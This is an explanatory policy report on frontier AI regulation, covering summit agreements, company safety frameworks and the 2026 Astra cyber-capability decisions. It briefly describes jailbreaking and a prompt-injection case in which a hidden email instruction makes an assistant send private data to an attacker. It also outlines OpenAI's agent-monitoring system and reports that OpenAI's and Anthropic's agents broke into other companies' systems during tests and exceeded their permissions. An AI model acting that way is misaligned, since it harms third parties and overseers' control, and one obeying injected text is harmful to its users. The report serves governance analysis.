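Whether a model acquires an ability also depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Some runs acquired an ability while others did not, and the odds of acquiring it changed gradually with scale, even where a single series of models showed a jump. This is a problem for frontier developers, who can hardly repeat a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars just to learn the odds.

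Researchers have made some progress in forecasting when models gain new abilities. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings and predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated pattern. The predictions relied on an internal mechanism that typically forms about 15% of the training run earlier. The predicted ranges held for all 15 models that Howe had set aside for checking. But the method requires a known internal precursor, and nobody has identified one for, say, planning a cyberattack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

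Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right that many of the published jumps came from how results were scored. But the first premise can hold without sudden jumps, because it requires only that developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do. Most of the later work supports that.

Gains after release would remain a problem even if every ability rose smoothly with training compute. The dispute over emergence is about what happens as models get larger, but many improvements come after the original training. Besides fine-tuning and added tools, Anderljung and colleagues mention asking a model to reason step by step, which users found greatly improved its answers, and using one model to search for better instructions for another.

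*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can differ widely in performance because of work done after pre-training. A forecast based on training compute alone would miss these differences.

Users also find faults that developers miss. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A test before release can use only the tools and techniques known at the time. That supports repeating tests after release, but it also means a single approval before release would give less assurance than it seems to.

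### Harmful use after release

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found ways around this training. Anderljung and colleagues describe "jailbreaking", in which someone words a request so that the model does what its developer tried to prevent. They also describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. For example, an email might look harmless to its recipient but contain text that makes an AI assistant send the recipient's private data to the attacker.

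Better safeguards may make these attacks harder, but the same output can still be helpful or harmful depending on who uses it. A company may want persuasive text for its staff newsletter, and a propagandist may want much the same text for a disinformation campaign. Nearly every restriction on bad uses therefore also blocks some good ones.

This premise is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers can neither monitor use nor close accounts.

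### How quickly capabilities spread

The 2023 paper supports its third premise with five examples. The times in the table are the paper's, but they cover several different things.

| Original model | What followed | Time | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates faces | Wide public use, including on fake social media accounts | Immediate | The developer published it |
| LLaMA, a language model from Meta | Public copies of its weights | About 1 week | People with permission to use it leaked it |
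| ChatGPT | Alpaca, a cheap imitation from Stanford | About 3 months | Researchers fine-tuned another model on an OpenAI model's outputs |
| GPT-3 | Gopher, a stronger model from DeepMind | About 7 months | Another company built its own |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | OpenFold, with similar abilities | About 2 years | Researchers reproduced it |

The LLaMA case was a security failure in which nobody had to reproduce the model. Alpaca cost less than $600, but Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that imitations of this kind fall short of the original. They also say their examples are not necessarily typical. In the two cases where others independently built something as good, it took them seven months and two years, so the table is better evidence that capabilities spread than that they always spread within weeks.

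Current measurements are more systematic. Epoch AI puts the average time for open-weight models to match the best closed models at about four months. UK AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both lags are much shorter than the two years for AlphaFold 2, and they support the premise better than the original examples did.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, as UK AISI calculated from METR's software data, a model four months behind the leader can do tasks about half as long, and one seven months behind can do tasks about a third as long. But people who fear a particular capability care more about when an open-weight model first has it than about how far ahead the leader is by then. On these figures, an open-weight model would have it about half a year after the leading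 model did.

Opponents of model rules argue that if a capability will be freely available within months whatever one government does, rules for developers in that country only delay its spread. Many of the leading open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which American rules may not reach. Supporters reply that the delay is useful if defenders use the time well. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the affected company has fixed it.

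How a capability spreads also affects which rule would help. Better security could prevent another leak like LLaMA's, and limits on release could have delayed the spread of StyleGAN. But only rules that also covered rival companies could stop them from building their own models, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

### Who bears the cost

Suppose a safeguard costs a company $50 million and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would do $200 billion of damage. The expected saving to society is $200 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion in compensation, its own expected saving is only $20 million, and a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy the safeguard.

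Real companies have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and their leaders' personal views. But competition discourages caution, since a company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The fourth premise isn't enough to justify regulating development. A government could instead make developers carry insurance or pay compensation for harm their models cause. The case for acting beforehand depends on how bad the harm could be, because insurance cannot undo a harm such as a pandemic. Anderljung and colleagues want to regulate only models whose harms would be too serious to remedy adequately afterwards.

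### Regulating uses and strengthening defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, reject the idea that safety depends mainly on the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they give the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving away a password. A model cannot distinguish a marketing department's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's. The text may be identical in both cases, and the harm may come from a link the criminal adds afterwards. A model that refused every such request would be useless for ordinary business.

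Email filters and browser warnings are in a better position because they can check the sender, the link and the website it leads to. They also work against emails written by people, or by models whose developers ignore the law. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. They accept the second premise, that nobody can make a widely used model safe against misuse, but draw the opposite conclusion from it.

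In their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, because hospitals, banks and factories take a long time to change how they work. They argue that this gives existing regulators and institutions time to adapt. They also criticise policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, because such policies are hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper, and a society that relies on them is badly prepared when they fail. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate protections so that no single failure is disastrous.

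On this view, money spent checking models might do more good if it went to repairing old hospital computers or detecting new diseases early. These measures help whether the attacker used a frontier model, an old one or no model at all.

Supporters of model rules mostly agree that such defences are needed. Anderljung and colleagues, for instance, recommend that companies selling synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. But supporters object to relying on rules about use. A hospital or bank will obey a rule about how it uses AI because a regulator can find and fine it, but a terrorist will not. In such cases, the developer may be the only party a regulator can reach before the harm occurs.

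Outside defences are also more likely to be enough against some threats than others. Defenders can learn from each phishing attempt but might get no practice against a new pathogen, so the argument from context is more persuasive for phishing than for biological weapons.

Anderljung and colleagues accept that their argument depends on frontier models remaining expensive to train. If millions of people could train one, regulators should focus instead on how models are used and on protecting against dangerous uses. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much training will cost in the future.

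### The increase over existing tools

Another objection is that a model should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to the danger people already face, which is called its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a way to assess this for open-weight models. Researchers specify the threat, find out how serious it already is and what defences exist, then look for evidence that the model makes it worse. They also state their assumptions and consider how easily defences could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to show how much open models added to the risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

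This demand is fair, and Anderljung and colleagues agree with it in principle. They say a capability is dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm.

The main difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with. If regulators compare each new model with those already available, a series of small increases in risk can escape notice. Suppose each of five releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% compared with the one before. No single increase looks alarming, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.5. California's SB 53 avoids this by excluding only information that people could find without any foundation model, so its basis for comparison doesn't shift each time a company releases a new one.

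The two sides also disagree about whether a lack of proof that models add to a risk is a reason to wait or a reason to require tests that would provide the proof. In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend using modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely the severe risks are. Their approach supports mandatory disclosure and testing more strongly than it supports banning a model, because a mistaken testing requirement does less damage than a mistaken ban.

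### Entrenching large companies

Rules for models may also protect leading companies from competition. A legal team and a testing department cost a large developer a small share of its revenue, but the same costs could stop a new one from starting. If the government licensed developers, a company with a licence would have an interest in keeping licences hard to get. Anderljung and colleagues list this concentration of power among the possible harms of their own proposal. They also warn that companies may shape the rules through their technical expertise, and that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse control over who may develop AI.

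One standard in the 2023 paper is that developers should be able to withdraw a model quickly if it proves dangerous. No open-weight developer of any size can meet this standard. A seemingly neutral rule could therefore leave the market to companies that sell access to closed models, and deprive outside researchers of models they can study freely.

Concentration could create its own safety problems if many products depend on the same few models. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people, as when every employer's software rejects the same applicant. Systems that shared training data reliably tended to fail the same people. Results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed, depending on how developers had adapted it. The experiments used much older models and didn't involve public-safety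 risks, so they show only that shared failures are possible.

Supporters of regulation usually reply that thresholds exempt small companies and that complying costs little compared with training a frontier model. This answers the concern about start-ups better than the concern about open weights. Anderljung and colleagues add that rules for the original developer can help smaller companies, which could then build on a model that someone has already checked. How much a rule favours large companies also depends on what it requires. A duty to publish test results costs little and lets rivals learn from them, whereas a licensing requirement gives officials the power to keep rivals out.

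### What the events of 2026 change

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents most directly support the conclusion that rules must cover development. They happened during the companies' own tests, so a law that covered only customers' uses would not have applied to them, which is a serious problem for the view that regulating uses is enough.

It is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's broader position, because the faults lay partly in how companies had set up and isolated the tests. A regulator could set rules for the testing environment, as it might for a chemical laboratory, without deciding which models are too dangerous to exist. But such rules would still apply to developers before release, which is much of what Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

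The same events give mixed evidence on whether developers bear enough of the consequences. OpenAI paused some of its training, which was expensive and which no law required. But it did so after its agents had broken into another company, and it is hard to know whether it would have paused without the publicity.

The incidents provide almost no evidence on the emergence dispute, which concerns how abilities grow with scale. They also don't settle how much models add to the risk of biological weapons, though the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to beginners. On entrenchment, Anthropic and OpenAI already limit their strongest cyber models to approved customers, so some concentration of access is happening without any legal requirement. It is too early to tell whether the state frontier laws will add to it.

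## What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley, Seoul and later summits

Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulating frontier models and proposed how to do it. Governments would set up a process for writing safety standards and updating them as the technology changed. They would require developers to register and report, and would protect whistleblowers, so that regulators knew what companies were doing. They would also enforce the standards, either by empowering an authority to penalise violations or by licensing the release, and perhaps the development, of frontier models.

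The paper proposed four standards for developers to start with:

- assess each model's risks thoroughly, including its dangerous capabilities and how well people can control it;
- let outside experts examine the model;
- follow a standard procedure that matches the release to the assessed risk, from no restrictions to no release at all;
- watch for new information after release, and repeat the assessment if something important emerges.

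It also mentioned stricter practices that needed more work, such as avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next. Companies and governments have since agreed to versions of all four standards, but the summits have not created any way to enforce them.

### The UK's nine practices

Five days before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described nine practices for frontier developers. Many leading companies had already committed to six of them in July 2023. The other three were responsible capability scaling, measures against misuse, and controls on training data.

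Responsible capability scaling guards against a company discovering that it has built a dangerous model with no plan for handling it. The company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and which protections each level of risk requires, and it prepares to pause if those protections are not ready. Each risk threshold should be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model has crossed it. Because a model's abilities can jump between tests, the document suggests a lower "buffer" threshold that triggers action early. It also advises companies to start with small or reversible releases, which rules out beginning with open weights.

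Model evaluations and red teaming guard against releasing a model whose abilities nobody understands. Red teamers act as attackers and look for ways to misuse or break a system. The UK document recommends testing smaller or earlier models before training a new one, then testing the new model during training, after training and after release. Outside testers should have enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model, and a version without safeguards. Otherwise they can't tell what a user could do after breaking the safeguards, or what someone who stole the model could do after removing them.

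Developers know far more about their models than governments or customers do. Model reporting and information sharing is meant to narrow this gap. Before a training run, for example, a developer would tell the government how much compute it planned to use and why the run did not pose an unacceptable risk. It would also report security incidents and near misses.

Security controls protect the model's weights and the company's other sensitive data from theft. A thief who took the weights early might get a model that did not yet have its safeguards.

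A reporting structure for vulnerabilities gives outsiders a clear way to tell the company about a fault, such as a new jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Without one, a researcher who finds a fault may have nobody to tell. Many software companies already run "bug bounty" programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws.

Tools that identify AI-generated material guard against deception, such as a fake recording of a politician. A developer might put a hidden watermark in the model's output, or keep a database of outputs that people could check a suspicious image against. The document describes this field as highly undeveloped.

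Research on AI risks guards against companies building models faster than anyone learns what could go wrong with them. The document gives frontier developers a particular responsibility for this research and asks them to collaborate with outside researchers.

To prevent and monitor misuse, the developer looks for signs that customers are trying to cause harm with a model once it is available, takes steps to prevent this, and keeps checking whether those steps work. The document also suggests preparing for the worst cases.

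Data input controls and audits come much earlier. A developer checks the training data and removes material likely to give the model dangerous abilities, and outsiders can audit the data too. If this works, the model has fewer dangerous abilities for a jailbreak to bring out.

The nine practices cover nearly everything that Anderljung and colleagues had asked of developers. But the government called its document a "potential menu" and warned that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable. It neither required nor ranked them, so a company could adopt an inexpensive form for reporting vulnerabilities and ignore the advice to prepare for a pause, which could mean losing a product.

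### What Bletchley committed governments to

About 150 representatives attended the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. According to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), these signatories represented most of the world's population and economy. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

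In the declaration, published by the UK government, the signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop national policies to match those risks. These policies could include safety testing tools, more transparency from developers, and more technical expertise in government. The signatories also agreed to support an international research network on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024. They encouraged, but did not require, developers to explain how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

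The Bletchley Declaration sets no deadline for the domestic policies, no penalties, and no level of risk at which a developer must stop. It lets countries take different approaches according to their circumstances and laws. It's hard to say how a government could break such an agreement, which probably helped the United States and China sign the same text.

The declaration says that bias, privacy and other present harms need attention, but its agenda for further work covers only frontier risks. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that Britain wanted to leave other risks to existing international processes and each country's own policies. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions military use as a further risk that was not the main subject on either day.

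The chair's summary also lists ideas that participants put off until later summits. Several expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some suggested that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or wanted any AI in critical infrastructure to have an off-switch that could not fail. Participants also debated open-source models but did not settle how to handle them.

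### Testing, institutes and a scientific report

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten AI businesses, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not part of it. According to the chair's summary, the group agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release.

In the agreement set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognise that they have an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", and plan to invest in their own testing "depending on their circumstances". The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The agreement does not give governments the power to delay a release because of a bad test result.

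Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) notes that the agreement was not binding and quotes Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, saying that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". The agreement did establish that others should test the companies' models too, though the companies still decided how to respond to the results.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to do this testing and its own research. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. US Vice-President Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute the same week. According to Axios, it would apply a risk management framework that NIST, the US standards agency, had already written. These institutes have probably been the summit's most useful result, because they gave the two governments technical staff who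 could test models themselves.

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim edition came out before the Seoul summit and the first full edition before the Paris summit. Governments have therefore had a common account of the evidence even when they disagreed about what to do.

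On 27 October, before the Bletchley summit, seven companies published their safety policies at Britain's request: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish such policies by a set deadline.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates as well as the main American developers. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The text, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, sets out roughly this procedure:

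1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and monitor how close the model is to them.
3. Explain which safeguards and security measures will keep the risk below the thresholds.
4. Develop or release the model further only if the remaining risk would stay below them. If no measure can achieve this, do not develop or release the model at all.

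Suppose a company decides that a model must not help someone with basic training make a known pathogen. Tests show that its new model could give that help without safeguards. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter, and asks testers to try to get past both. If the testers fail after a serious effort, the company may judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model. If they succeed quickly, it has to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. If the weights would be dangerous if stolen and the company can't protect them, it should stop developing the model.

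The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to explain publicly how they were carrying it out. They could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

The commitment to stop is much stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. But each company chooses its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments may advise on the thresholds "as appropriate". A company may change its approach if it says so publicly and gives its reasons, so it could raise a threshold just before a model reached it without obviously breaking the commitments.

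Governments made their own agreements at Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that the same ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing at Bletchley issued the leaders' declaration. A larger group of 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These would mark the point at which a model's capabilities, such as helping to build biological or chemical weapons, became too dangerous without further safeguards. Shared thresholds would have removed much of the companies' freedom to set their own, but more than two years later governments were still proposing to define them.

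### Who published a framework

The companies' deadline was the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tallies all twenty signatories. The table compares its count from around March 2025 with its count from December.

| | About March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 11 | 12 |
| Published something else on AI governance or safety | 2 | 2 |
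| Published neither | 7 | 6 |

xAI's framework was still a draft in the earlier count. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia was the only company to move from the bottom row to the top during the year. The six that had still published nothing in December were 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

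Of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul, ten had a framework at both dates. The ten included the developers of the leading American models, so the missing frameworks mattered less than one might think from the numbers. But among the other six, Mistral and Zhipu publish open-weight models, which they can't withdraw if something goes wrong.

Publishing a framework fulfills only part of the commitments. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported just after the deadline that most of the original signatories had not met them in full. It named Meta and xAI, which had published documents, and Mistral, which had not.

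In the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), nine of the twelve published frameworks stated conditions for halting a release, eight stated conditions for halting development, and only six did both. By this measure, fewer than a third of the twenty Seoul signatories had written down their full promise to stop. The count doesn't show whether any of the six would stop in practice.

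### Paris

The Paris meeting, which its hosts called the AI Action Summit, gave much more attention to investment, jobs, public services and the environment than the earlier summits had. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined.

The United States and Britain, which had founded the first safety institutes, stayed outside the main agreement for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could destroy a young industry. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The agreement also contained little about the kind of testing the institutes did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity because it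 had not treated the risks with enough urgency.

### From "safety" to "security"

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change. But the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that it would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. According to the chair's summary of the Bletchley summit, the institute was to explore all the risks, "from social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control.

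In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would still make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and would concentrate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Its new tasks included looking for security flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems, and resisting what the government saw as burdensome foreign regulation. Later that year it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek.

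In Britain, the change affected what the institute studies more than how it tests. The institute has continued to study agents that exceed their permissions, and it has also worked on persuasion, which is not a traditional security problem. In the United States, the government's purpose also changed. The American body exists partly to assess rivals' systems, which makes it harder to build the scientific cooperation with China that the Bletchley Declaration envisaged.

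Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that Britain had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's work. The AI Security Institute already tests advanced models and could also help people harmed by biased systems. Its name is another concern, because "security" suggests an enemy. No criminal or hostile state was directing OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face, and a body that looked only for attackers might have paid too little attention to that danger beforehand.

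Supporters say the change directs public effort to the most serious threats. Kyle presented it as the next step in protecting people from those who would use AI against them. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, argued that officials had used security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. There are also practical reasons for the narrower remit. Skilled testers are scarce, intelligence agencies hold information about weapons that a civilian institute lacks, and officials who must decide what counts as political bias will struggle to keep the trust of both sides.

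The practical case is stronger than Lutnick's. It justifies moving work on bias to another public body, however, and neither government's announcement created one.

### New Delhi and the Call for Control

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It focused on development and on giving more countries access to AI. Dozens of governments, including China and this time also the United States, endorsed the final declaration, but it relied on voluntary cooperation and set no limits for frontier developers.

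Frontier risks again became a main topic of international discussion after the break-ins of that summer. On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes its main demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

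The Seoul commitments leave a developer to decide what to do when its model crosses a threshold. The Call would give governments some of that power by bringing them together when a threshold is crossed, but it doesn't specify what they could order the developer to do.

According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed the Call, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. Eleven of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul are headquartered in the United States, China or France. The Call is not binding, creates no agency or testing regime, and does not specify where the thresholds would be.

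UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the global call to control frontier AI models and, on the same day, a brief on AI safety and loss of human control from the UN's new scientific panel on AI (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026).

Two days later, the Security Council heard from Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, and secure channels for governments and infrastructure operators to warn one another of new threats. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

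Governments outside the Call were divided over international rules. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public cannot be left to technology companies. His French counterpart called for an international framework, and China's ambassador for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. But Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted each government to develop its own expertise and share best practices with others.

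Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination but said the situation urgently needed practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). Incident reporting may be the easiest measure to start with, since Bengio, Altman, Amodei and the Call all support it and it doesn't require a new regulator. Verification would be much harder without American support, because inspectors would need access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

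## How company frontier safety frameworks work

The frameworks that companies promised at Seoul began with a proposal by METR in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and found that most follow the same steps, but they differ in how precisely they define danger and in what would make the company stop.

### From naming a hazard to releasing a model

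A company begins by naming the hazards it will watch for, and the later steps apply only to those hazards. Of the twelve frameworks METR lists, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons and at least ten cover cyberattack. Six cover AI that automates AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia list manipulation. Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

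Next, the company describes how the harm could come about, in what safety researchers call a threat model. In one of Meta's, small groups with low or moderate skill learn to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably. The company uses the threat model to decide which abilities to look for. If such a group could find a recipe for a virus but couldn't grow it, a model that explained the recipe more clearly would add little, but one that could work out why the cells used to grow the virus kept dying might remove the main obstacle.

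The company then chooses a point on that path as its capability threshold. Nine frameworks have such thresholds, but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia do not. Most companies describe the threshold in words. Microsoft describes four levels, from a model that gives only public information about weapons to one that greatly lowers the barriers for an unskilled attacker. It prefers descriptions to numbers because methods of assessing these risks are still new. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which leave less room for argument but may not reflect the real danger.

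Nine frameworks specify when the company will test its models, usually during training and before and after release. Seven also commit the company to bringing out a model's full abilities in tests, because a test that misses some abilities can make a dangerous model look safe.

If a model reaches a threshold, the company applies the safeguards tied to that threshold. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include protection for the model's weights, and all twelve include limits on how people can use the model. The company then has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or, under some frameworks, to keep training it.

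Finally, the company reports what it found. According to The Decoder, OpenAI promised in 2025 to publish separate reports on each new model's capabilities and safeguards. All twelve frameworks also provide for revisions, so a company can change any of these steps later.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes that version as covering more kinds of risk.

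OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025. In August 2026 the company promised to revise it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that a framework to codify its new practices was still in progress. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new version among its posts between 7 October and 9 November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
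| Version | 3.0, February 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 |
| Main hazards | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, sabotage by a model | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| A threshold for weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background (wording of version 2.2) | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Uplift for attackers with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
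| Response | Regular public reports on the risks and safeguards | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | A reviewed argument that the model is safe enough to release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Internal governance bodies |
| If rivals are less careful | No promise to pause without a significant lead | May adjust its requirements | May not adopt every measure |

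"Misalignment" here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

The three weapons thresholds are similar, but the same model could reach some and not others. Suppose a model greatly helps a small team of trained biologists but doesn't help a student. It would not reach OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns novices, and it would probably not have reached Anthropic's either. It might reach Google DeepMind's, because a small trained team could count as an attacker with medium resources. Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how much harm the model adds, which is harder than testing whether the model can help.

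OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world that has no generative AI. Like the baseline in SB 53, both stay fixed as new models come out, so small increases in risk are counted together. Anthropic did not specify a baseline in its earlier wording.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had removed mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it would address them through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal duties, does cover harmful manipulation, as well as loss of control. The two documents also differ on self-improvement, which is a tracked category only in the Preparedness Framework.

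At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The leaders understand the model better than any outsider, but they are also responsible for the revenue the company would lose from a delay.

Each company has also left itself room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the change does not increase overall risk. That condition may not restrain OpenAI much, because once a dangerous model is on the market, it could argue that a second one adds little risk, and another company could then say the same about a third. Google DeepMind's framework has stated since February 2025 that its adoption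 of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 show how a framework works in practice. On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, the company concluded it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

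A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them;
- given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that has reached the Critical level needs safeguards while it is still in development, and the company must halt development until it has specified them. OpenAI found only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, but it began to act immediately. It required isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and paused internal Astra work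 that did not yet meet the new requirements.

Some training continued, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that part of the work on Astra met the new standard while a significant number of tasks remained paused. This satisfied the duty to halt only if the controls amounted to a proper Critical standard, and only OpenAI judged whether they did.

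The monitoring begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts OpenAI's staff, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

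On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, but its training data might have included some of those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

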